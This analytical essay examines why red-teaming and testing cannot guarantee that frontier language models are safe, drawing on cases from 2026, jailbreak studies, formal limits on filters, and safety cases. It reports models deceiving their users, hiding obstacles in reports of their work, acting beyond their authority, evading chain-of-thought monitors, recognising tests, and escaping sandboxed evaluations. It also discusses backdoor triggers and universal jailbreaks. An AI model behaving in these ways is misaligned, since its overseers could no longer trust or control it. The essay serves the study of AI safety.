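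Even specialists can disagree about the same system. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, summarises the biological tests in its system card. The high-level tests showed a slight decline from the previous version, GPT-6 Astra. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses. The evaluators may have measured different skills, so they could all be right. But a developer that had commissioned only one of these evaluations could have formed quite a different view of the risk.

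### Deadlines and commercial interest

None of the six exercises led to a decision not to release the model. Feffer and colleagues suggest that conflicting interests may keep an internal team from ever recommending this, while outsiders who might recommend it often have no power to impose it. This explanation is plausible, but the six cases are weak evidence for it. Companies mostly publish red-teaming reports about models they have released, so a search for reports is likely to miss models they abandoned. A company may also have fixed a model well enough to justify releasing it.

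The pace of releases is a more recent concern. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. That is less than half the time that two of the earlier exercises spent on red-teaming alone. The short interval leaves less time for slow work by human experts. It doesn't prove that the tests were hasty, because OpenAI could have started testing the new model before releasing the old one, and automated attacks are faster than manual ones.

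Developers reply that they can commit to acting on the results. Anthropic recommends that companies tie red-teaming to clear conditions for developing or releasing a model. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block the model even from internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model needs a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee the decisions.

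All these checks remain within the organisation. Two years earlier, Ahmad and colleagues had written for OpenAI that red-teaming needs thresholds set by outsiders and ways to hold someone accountable for the risks it uncovers.

### Models that recognise a test

A test of a model's behaviour is less informative if the model can tell it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that during one experimental training run, the share of test responses in which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such figures can understate how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

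Tests can make a model look safer than it is in real use, if it behaves well only under observation, but they can also make it look less safe. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compared how often models obeyed warnings in tests and in real use. Models that often reasoned about the test itself obeyed warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is about. For instance, a model that thinks an exercise measures persistence might push past a warning that it would obey in real use. Because the error can go in either direction, it is hard to correct. The tests still had some value, because models that did better on them generally did better in real use too.

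OpenAI tries to make its tests more realistic, but more capable models get better at spotting invented data and contrived obstacles, so it also bases tests on its employees' actual work. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal tasks for its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra set off about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI notes that models' ability to recognise tests limits what its alignment results can show.

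A model can do better than its predecessor on one safety test and worse on another. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model would go beyond its permitted target when given a difficult or impossible task. Without the safeguards of the live service, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. But the UK's AI Security Institute found that, in a simulation, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software the victim relies on), according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

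Both results can be right because the two tests used different tasks. GPT-6 Astra may have learned to respect limits in situations like the one that had embarrassed OpenAI, but not in others. It may also have recognised one test more easily than the other. Either way, a score of zero on the company's test did not mean it would stay within its limits elsewhere.

### Whether testing mainly manages public unease

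Spelda and Stritecky think these weaknesses matter less to companies than one might expect, because the tests also help put companies in a position to declare their models safe or dangerous. They borrow the security scholar Didier Bigo's idea of "(in)securitisation", the risk-management routines through which organisations gain this kind of position. Scholars first applied the idea to subjects such as migration and terrorism.

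On this account, companies that cannot provide the guarantees governments want publicly acknowledge the danger and announce research or testing to address it. The routine of training, attack and retraining gives these announcements substance. Governments may then build the same routine into policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI did this with red-teaming, until his successor's administration rescinded it in January 2025. In Spelda and Stritecky's view, by issuing the order the government had accepted the routine as sufficient for safety.

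The argument explains well why companies publicise a procedure whose limits they know. It also fits Feffer and colleagues' review of public comments to a US standards agency, which led them to think that talk of red-teaming does more to calm regulators than to offer a concrete solution. But red-teaming can reduce harm as well as reassure the public. For example, during tests of DALL-E 2, an earlier image generator, red-teamers got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before release.

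The claim that testing *mainly* manages unease requires evidence that testing seldom changes what companies do when change is expensive. Evidence against it would include a company giving up a valuable release because of its own tests, or test results that reliably predicted which models would cause trouble after release. Spelda and Stritecky could reply that a cancelled release is itself a reassuring public gesture. But if they said this about every cancellation, nothing a company did could count as evidence against their claim.

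### GPT-6.1 Astra and what came after it

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra the following month. *The Wall Street Journal* broke the story, and most other accounts rely on its interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and telling users what work it had done.

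In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always report its actions accurately. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the *Journal* did not name.

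The model had become less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to make an agent persist through obstacles while staying within its limits. A day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI held back a model that was better at finishing work, which is what its customers pay for.

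Internal tests kept a commercially attractive model from the public, which counts against the strongest version of the securitisation argument. But OpenAI was also under other pressures to delay. It had just paused some work on its most capable models after a security incident, and its chief executive had joined calls for slower development. It also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, so the delay hurt its business less than it would have hurt a company with no other leading model. The tests that stopped the release concerned the model's own conduct, so the case does not show that OpenAI would give up a release over jailbreaks.

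OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, seven weeks later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes it as OpenAI's most capable model for complex professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, has a section called "Blocker Deception", a failure in which a model conceals or misrepresents an obstacle that kept it from finishing a task.

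In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. Both had also become easier to jailbreak, so OpenAI changed which high-risk requests they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

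The omissions closely resemble one of the two faults that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but the quoted results compare it with GPT-6 Astra, so they do not show how much OpenAI had fixed. Thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a more capable model's good results are more likely to mislead. He also suspects that GPT-6.2 held back on the biological tests because it detected that it was being tested. That is his best guess from uneven scores, and OpenAI has not reported it as a finding.

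OpenAI based the release on more than the alignment scores. It says it evaluates whether all the protections together are sufficient for a model's abilities and access. For GPT-6.2, it expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and limited the version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests to a small group of approved users. The company also says it now uses safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use.

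This is a sensible way to decide, since no single safeguard is reliable. But it lets a company accept a worse result than before on one test by pointing to a stronger safeguard elsewhere, and outsiders have no fixed pass mark to hold it to. Internal tests can stop a release, as the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra shows, but the evidence for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that much still depends on the company's judgement of what is good enough.

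### When the tests themselves do harm

Red-teamers have to think like attackers and read disturbing material. Ahmad and colleagues warn that this can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend fair pay, informed consent and mental health support.

Tests of AI agents can also harm outsiders. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer gives it tools and a target, often with weaker safeguards than customers would get. The test is safe only if the target is artificial and the model cannot reach anything else. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

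OpenAI has had similar incidents. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a cybersecurity evaluation, one of its experimental models gained access to a database belonging to Australia's health system. On 20 September, an agent in a training run that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that a monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the run.

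These incidents show that a model can do harm before it is released, so a developer has to count its own tests among the risks. Skipping the tests would not remove the danger, because an untested model could do the same things on a customer's computer. OpenAI later resumed training its most capable models after cutting off their access to the live internet. It also isolates them from the underlying computers and monitors all internal uses that involve tools.

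OpenAI tests these barriers by having teams of its strongest models try to break through them and reach the internet. This is red-teaming of the test environment itself, and it carries the same danger. If the models succeed and no other barrier stops them, the test will cause the kind of escape it was meant to prevent.

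## Why passing tests does not amount to a guarantee

Spelda and Stritecky object that testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. This objection would apply even if a developer had skilled testers, no deadline and a model that could not recognise a test. Spelda and Stritecky take the argument from work on ordinary software by John Symons, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, and Jack Horner.

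### From program paths to prompts

Most programs contain instructions of the form "if this is true, do one thing; otherwise, do another". Each of these branches can double the number of paths a computer can take through the program. Ten branches give 1,024 paths, and 30 give about a billion. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, call this growth the "path-complexity catastrophe". They give the example of a 1,000-line program with a branch every ten lines, which has about 10^30 paths. At one test per second, trying them all would take trillions of times the age of the universe. Symons and Horner's *Software Intensive Science* (2014) puts the practical limit for testing every path at about 100 million paths, or roughly 300 lines of code, compared with at least a million lines in the Linux operating system.

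Unlike most programs, a language model performs much the same sequence of calculations whatever the prompt, so the variety in its behavior comes from the inputs. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^20, or about 10^94, possible prompts of 20 tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many real prompts are far longer. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, but a developer can't dismiss the strange ones. Spelda and Stritecky cite a 2023 study in which Zou and others used an automated search to find strings that made several models comply with a wide range of harmful requests.

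Instead of testing a program, programmers can sometimes prove mathematically that it meets a written specification. Symons and Horner acknowledge that model checking, a widely used way of doing this, has produced impressive practical results, but they argue that no software that has to do arithmetic can be completely verified. Language models present an earlier problem, because a proof needs an exact specification and nobody has written one that separates harmful answers from harmless ones in every context.

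These numbers rule out exhaustive testing, but testing can still be informative. A pollster can estimate the views of 200 million voters from a sample of a thousand because the margin of error depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size. The same holds for prompts if the tester can draw them at random from the prompts that matter.

### What a clean test record can show

Suppose a developer tests a model on 10,000 prompts drawn at random from ordinary use and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.0003. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 0.03%.

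That sounds reassuring until one multiplies it by the number of users. A service that handles 100 million requests a day could have a failure rate of 0.03% and fail 30,000 times a day. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Longer clean records give tighter limits:

| Random tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures a day at that rate, with 100 million requests |
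|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

To reach the last row, the developer would have to check three full days of traffic and find no failures. A person, or more likely another model, would also have to judge all 300 million answers correctly. If the judge overlooks a certain kind of failure, the limit doesn't apply to that kind.

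Symons and Horner doubt that statistics of this sort apply to software at all, because standard methods assume that errors behave like random variables and there is no assurance that errors in branching programs do. Spelda and Stritecky likewise argue that inferring a language model's overall reliability from a sample of tests requires an assumption about how its errors are distributed, and that nobody knows that distribution.

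This objection to the calculation above seems too strong. When a tester draws prompts at random from a fixed collection, the share that would fail is a definite number, and the sample puts a limit on it however complicated the program is. The objection is much stronger when it concerns the future, because the limit applies to one version of a model and one pattern of use, and both change. Symons and Horner point out that adding code to a program whose errors are statistically well behaved can produce one whose errors are not. A developer that retrains a model has a similar problem, since the earlier tests were run on the old version.

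New uses can expose failures even without an attacker. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began using a model trained for long-running tasks, it failed in ways that the company's pre-release evaluations had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole chains of actions before restoring limited access. The earlier tests may have worked as designed, but people were now using the model for a different kind of work.

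### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A failure rate is an average that weights each prompt by how often it occurs, so a prompt that almost nobody sends hardly affects the rate. An attacker changes how often prompts occur by deliberately sending the rare ones that make the model fail.

Suppose one prompt in a million in ordinary use gets past a model's refusals. A test of 10,000 random prompts has a 99% chance of finding no failures, and that result would put the failure rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The limit would be correct for the kind of use sampled, but at 100 million requests a day, ordinary users would still run into about 100 failures. The limit would not apply to an attacker who finds one of these prompts, if it works every time and he sends nothing else, because the model would then fail on 100% of his requests.

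Red-teamers deal with this by searching for failures as an attacker would. Their results measure the effort needed to find one. If a team finds nothing in 1,000 hours, people with the same skills, tools and ideas would probably need a long time to break the model. This can be valuable, because many attackers will give up sooner. But the developer can't use those 1,000 hours to calculate a limit on what the next group will find, since that group may try something the first never considered.

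The problem is worse if someone has tampered with the training data. Spelda and Stritecky mention poisoned models, which behave well until a trigger appears in the input, and deceptively aligned models, which only appear to share their developers' aims. If the trigger were a sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it would be one of about 6 × 10^18 possible sequences. A tester sampling at random would have almost no chance of hitting it.

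### Formal limits on filters and training

Some researchers have tried to prove that particular safeguards cannot be perfect, no matter how long the developer tests them. The implications of their proofs depend heavily on the assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studies filters that judge text by its meaning, for example by whether it explains how to commit a crime. It shows that no filter can sort all computer programs into harmful and harmless without error. This follows from Rice's theorem, which states that any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can determine correctly, for every program, whether it has that property. Harmful behaviour is a property of this kind.

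Rice's theorem assumes an idealised computer with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real machines, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. They add that working out what real programs do is also hard, as the history of virus detection shows. Even where the theorem applies, a developer can still err on the side of caution by using a filter that blocks every program it cannot verify. Such a filter will let no malware through, but it will also block a great deal of useful code.

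Their other main result holds for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any code a user specifies, and that a forbidden text remains forbidden in coded form if the recipient can decode it. For any innocent-looking answer, some code would turn a forbidden text into exactly that answer. A filter that checks only the answer cannot determine whether the user has the key. To be certain of stopping every forbidden text, it would have to block this answer and, by the same reasoning, every other answer, so the only consistent policies are to allow everything or nothing.

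The proof works because it treats the mere possibility of a hidden meaning as a reason to block. By that standard, a filter would have to block every text, since any text might be in cipher. A developer that wants few failures, but doesn't need a guarantee of none, can judge by the likely meaning instead. Its filters can also examine the user's request. Glukhov and colleagues don't claim to have proved that filtering requests is impossible, although they argue that predicting the effect of program-like instructions runs into the same undecidable problem. Finally, the proof assumes that the model can carry out the encoding accurately. In 2023, models often made mistakes even in arithmetic, but Glukhov and colleagues expected that access to tools for running code could satisfy this assumption.

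They also describe a weakness that a user might be able to exploit without code, by combining answers that are each harmless into something harmful. He would need to know how the parts fit together, which limits how much the model adds to what he could already do, but he might learn some of that from the model too.

Spelda and Stritecky cite Glukhov and colleagues as showing that filtering cannot repair the weaknesses of alignment because the problem is "formally undecidable". This overstates what the theorem proves about real systems, though Spelda and Stritecky add that classifiers can make jailbreaking harder. Glukhov and colleagues recommend that developers treat misuse as a computer security problem and rely more on access controls and user monitoring, as security engineers do with other problems they cannot fully solve.

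Alignment training faces a different theoretical limit. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf et al., 2023) proves, within its framework, that if a model has any chance of showing a behaviour, some prompt can trigger it, and that the probability of success rises with the length of the prompt. Training that makes a behaviour rare without removing it therefore leaves the model vulnerable to hostile prompts. This applies to RLHF, because even in the ideal case it doesn't reduce any answer's probability to zero.

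A simplified calculation shows why prompt length matters. It treats the model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and one harmful, and gives the harmful one an initial probability of one in a million. The model then weights each generator by how likely it is to have produced the prompt. If each sentence of the prompt is twice as likely to come from the harmful generator, each sentence doubles that generator's odds. The odds are about even after 20 sentences, and the harmful generator has a probability of 99.9% after 30. If the harmful generator were a thousand times less likely at the start, an attacker would need only about ten more sentences.

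A real model may not behave like this mixture. Its developer can train it to become more cautious as a conversation grows more suspicious, so extra sentences might make a refusal more likely. The theorem also shows only that a suitable prompt exists, not that an attacker can find it in a reasonable time or that it will get past a separate filter. Wolf and colleagues present early ChatGPT jailbreaks, in which users led the model to act as a malicious persona, as a large-scale demonstration of their result. But those jailbreaks are equally consistent with the theorem and with the competing objectives that Wei and colleagues proposed, so they don't confirm that the framework describes real models.

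Filters outside the model also have limits. Ball and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, find significant computational barriers to filtering both prompts and answers. Their results rely on standard cryptographic assumptions that certain problems take impractically long to solve, as does the encryption that protects online banking. The intuition is that a filter must use much less computing power than the model it protects, or it would make every answer much more expensive. In principle, a prompt can then contain something that the model has enough computing power to work out but the filter does not.

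This result concerns filters with black-box access, which see the model's inputs and outputs but not how it processes them. It doesn't rule out monitors that read the model's internal state, or better judgement within the model itself. Ball and colleagues in fact conclude that developers cannot separate a system's intelligence from its judgement. Their proof also concerns the worst case, so it does not show how often an ordinary attacker would defeat a particular filter. None of the other theorems gives a failure rate either, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs at least a rough estimate of it.

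### Acceptable risk and the safety case

Symons and Horner concede that probably no working scientist in software verification is aiming for the perfection they say is impossible. Other engineers don't aim for it either. Aircraft and reactors sometimes have accidents, but regulators license them if they consider the remaining risk low enough. Developers can fairly reply that engineering normally comes without an absolute guarantee, and that critics should ask whether the risk is acceptable.

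The aviation and nuclear power industries answer that question with structured arguments called safety cases, which OpenAI says it now uses too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for AI developers in general, and takes "safe enough" to mean posing no unacceptable risk. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still describe the debate about safety cases for leading AI systems as being in its early stages.

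A safety case requires more than good test results. The developer has to state a main claim, divide it into smaller claims, give evidence for each one and explain why together they support the main claim. Suppose the main claim is that hardly anyone can get serious help with a weapon from a model. The developer might argue that refusals, a filter and account monitoring each miss one dangerous request in 100. If the three fail independently, only one dangerous request in a million gets past them all. But if the same disguise works against all three, the figure could be as high as one in 100. A safety case states the assumption of independence explicitly, so a reviewer can ask for evidence of it.

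How much passing tests proves also depends on the kind of safety argument a developer makes. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four. A developer can argue that a system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that control measures would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy despite being capable of harm, or, for far more powerful systems, that credible AI advisers consider it safe. Tests can support the first argument fairly well, because a model that fails at a dangerous task even with its safeguards off and expert help probably adds little to an attacker's abilities. This argument gets weaker as models improve, and Anthropic could hardly use it for Mythos 5, which is skilled at hacking. A developer in that position has to argue from safeguards or trustworthiness, where passing tests proves less.

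In its guidelines *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI writes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges with each level of capability.

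The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical part of the guidelines, which covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should look for flaws in training tasks that would reward cheating, and should penalise attempts to exploit the test environment. They should track how often models recognise tests and set thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors. Developers should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

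The guidelines also try to stop a team from approving its own work too easily. Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that someone outside the training team must write a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument and assesses the risk independently, and the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. A discovery that undermines the safety case, such as a new security vulnerability, should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

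These guidelines address some of the weaknesses of ordinary testing. A dissenter can ask whether the tests resemble real use or whether two safeguards share a flaw, and a plan for pausing means that new evidence can overturn an approval. However, The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. They address what a model might do during training, so a training run could satisfy them all and still produce a model that users can easily jailbreak.

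An aircraft manufacturer also starts from a stronger position than an AI developer. It knows a good deal about how its materials fail and has decades of accident records, whereas an AI developer may first see a new ability in the model it is about to release. AI developers also face attackers who look for another way in after the first is blocked, while storms don't adapt to a stronger wing. And an aircraft manufacturer has to satisfy a regulator that can refuse a licence. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own executives hold the veto over training, although internal oversight bodies can see the safety case and auditors are supposed to get enough access to verify it.

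Outside assessors have since begun to examine some of the claims. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the company as saying that their first assessments will complement its safety cases. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' safeguards, that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The argument therefore doesn't rest on the claim about testing alone. But the four claims are not fully independent, because a model that hid its reasoning well could make several of them look true.

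Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI later called for all AI developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before they build more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without falling behind rivals, and cited the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September. Like a safety case, the proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer, but somebody still has to decide how much evidence is sufficient.

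### Small models for a single field

Spelda and Stritecky propose reducing the testing problem by training many small models for particular fields, alongside general models that can attempt almost any task. In 2025, they counted models of up to eight billion parameters as small because these could run on affordable hardware. They argue that developers could align and red-team a narrow model more thoroughly, that the people it affects could take part more easily, and that existing regulators could oversee it, such as an employment regulator for a model used in hiring.

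They give three examples of such models. LinkedIn built EON-8B from Meta's Llama 3.1 to match candidates with jobs and explain the matches, and reported that it did as well as or better than much larger general models. Another team adapted Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, to turn plain-language requests into code for the process that supplies hardware to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The adapted model outperformed GPT-4-turbo, even though the larger model had examples of the task in its prompt. A third team adapted versions of Llama 2 for chip-design uses, including an engineering assistant, a generator of design scripts and a tool for analysing bugs. The best version, with 13 billion parameters, matched or beat a general model with 70 billion on individual tasks. It was slightly above Spelda and Stritecky's size limit, but a version with seven billion parameters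 also did well.

These examples show that small models can do specialised work well and cheaply, but not that they are safer. The comparisons that Spelda and Stritecky report concern performance and cost. The claim that alignment is "arguably" more manageable is their own addition, and they admit that aligning and red-teaming an eight-billion-parameter model is still challenging.

One possible reason for this comes from the coverage argument. The number of possible prompts depends on the vocabulary and the input length, not on the model's purpose or number of parameters. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows around 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, about 100 million times as many as in the earlier example. Restricting the model to hiring reduces the number of prompts honest users will send, which makes a representative test easier to build, but it doesn't restrict what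 an attacker can type.

All three examples also started from general models. Training Llama on job matching teaches it to match jobs, but the model may still have whatever else it learned in pre-training. Developers can try to remove harmful knowledge, a process called unlearning, but Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that this is hard to do durably without damaging useful abilities.

Adaptation can even make a model less safe. Spelda and Stritecky report a finding by Qi and others that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. This is plausible if refusals depend heavily on the first few words of an answer, because training on examples in which the model always helps may make it less likely to start with a refusal. A company that adapts a tested model for a narrow purpose therefore can't rely on the original developer's test results and has to test the model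 again. Many companies that adapt small models will have less red-teaming experience than the large developers.

Limiting the inputs a system can accept or the outputs it can return gives much firmer protection than assigning it a narrow purpose. If a hiring system can return only one of five fixed ratings, no prompt can make it explain how to build a weapon, whatever information its underlying model contains. Glukhov and colleagues describe such restrictions, in which a provider allows only pre-approved inputs or outputs, and note that they make a model less useful. EON-8B writes explanations in free text, so it would need other safeguards. Fixed ratings also would not prevent discrimination, because a system could still rate qualified applicants from one group lower.

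Small models also have an advantage that does not depend on test coverage. Many of them cannot help with the most dangerous tasks, so their developers can still argue from incapacity, which the makers of the strongest models are becoming less able to do. For hiring or chip design, it makes sense to choose a model that is no more capable than the job requires. The proposal helps less with general assistants, which people use because they can ask them about almost anything.

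## What measured jailbreaks show about current models

Several groups outside the leading AI companies now attack those companies' models and publish what they find. In mid-2026, two groups reported different results for GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's leading model. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, tried 1,500 attacks and found no universal jailbreak. Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found universal jailbreaks in every round of their tests. These results can both be right because the two groups tested in different ways.

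### How researchers calculate a success rate

A jailbreak study starts with a list of harmful requests. Researchers put each request into an attack and send it to the model. A judge then decides from the answer whether the attack worked. The judge can be a person, but studies with many thousands of answers usually use software, often another language model. Researchers calculate the attack success rate from these verdicts.

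An attack success rate differs from the failure rate in ordinary use, which can be very low. OpenAI estimates in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that about nine in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in ordinary ChatGPT use would break the company's rules on harassment.

A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing too much, and one that refused every request would score 0% but be useless. Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, therefore ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and also shows how often they refuse harmless requests. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research group GovAI, recommends that all developers publish both kinds of figure on shared tests, since there is no agreed way to compare their safeguards.

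OpenAI's results show why both are needed. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided refusing 98.9% of harmless biology requests, compared with 91.7% for GPT-5.5. But on the most dangerous biology requests, the share of safe answers fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are for the models alone, without the filters OpenAI puts around them.

### Why repeated attempts matter

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

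1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is about 10% after ten attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. A developer could therefore truthfully report that 99% of attempts fail, even though an attacker who keeps trying can expect to succeed.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Suppose a model always complies with one request in 100 and always refuses the other 99. The average success rate is still 1% per attempt, but repeating a refused request never works. An attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than the formula predicts, but the developer may notice the failed attempts and ban the account.

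The security company Gray Swan (2025) and AISI held a public competition to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways. Over a month, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, and 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. If each attempt independently had a 3.4% chance of success, a person would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 97% chance in 100. But 3.4% is an average across strong and weak models, easy and hard targets, and beginners and experts, so the actual odds varied.

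### Judges that miscount

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, and most of the rest took theirs from earlier work or relied on whatever criteria their automated judge used.

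Wan and colleagues then gave eight automated judges the same 1,040 answers from two small Llama models. The success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the judge. A human annotator found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. But one judge's ratings made Llama 2 look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3, and another's showed the reverse. The first judge had missed many answers to requests for fake news, while the second had counted refusals as harmful because they mentioned bombs.

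Even with the same judge, the success rate depends on which scores count as a success. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. When the researchers counted scores of 3 or more as successes, the rate was 4.6%, but it fell to 1.3% when they counted only 5s.

Large differences are more trustworthy, because the choice of judge can reverse a gap of a few points but is unlikely to explain a gap of 50. The eight judges all agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. In a further comparison, all eight ranked one type of attack above another by at least 58 percentage points. However, Wan and colleagues used only two models, both several years old, and their human labels came from one person.

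An answer can also look harmful but be wrong. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) collected 154 answers in which models gave deliberately false instructions instead of refusing. Five existing methods of judging jailbreaks counted between 57% and 96% of these answers as successful. The researchers also rearranged the steps of ordinary how-to guides so that the instructions could no longer work. For three of the five methods, the verdict changed less than 17% of the time.

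Wu and colleagues built a judge that checks each step of an answer against online sources and then checks the order of the steps. On three of four public benchmarks, it rejected between 22% and 51% of the sampled answers that earlier judges had counted as successes. It still accepted 42% of the answers meant to be false, though nobody had verified that all of them were. Even a useless answer means the model failed to refuse, and the attacker's next attempt may produce a correct one. Wu and colleagues therefore offer their method as an addition to ordinary tests of refusal.

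For hacking, researchers can avoid much of this problem by checking whether the model completes the task. OpenAI did this with the best universal jailbreak its automated search had found for GPT-5.6 Sol. With the blocking safeguards switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of cybersecurity tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it. Earlier researchers had found that jailbreaks often made a model's answers worse, but this one barely lowered the model's performance on these tasks.

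### Four models under the same attacks

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of leading developers. It tested four closed models in July 2026 with 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbroken open-weight model drafted the requests. Half were technical questions that outside specialists reviewed, and the rest were less technical but plainly harmful.

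The attacks came from a collection of 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public sources. Software combined them at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so FAR.AI tested the attacks in three stages. An attack first had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain, then on at least half of another 24. FAR.AI called it universal if, in the third stage, it worked on at least three quarters of all 72. The first stage should lose few universal attacks, because an attack that works on exactly three quarters of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four of eight chosen at random.

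| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
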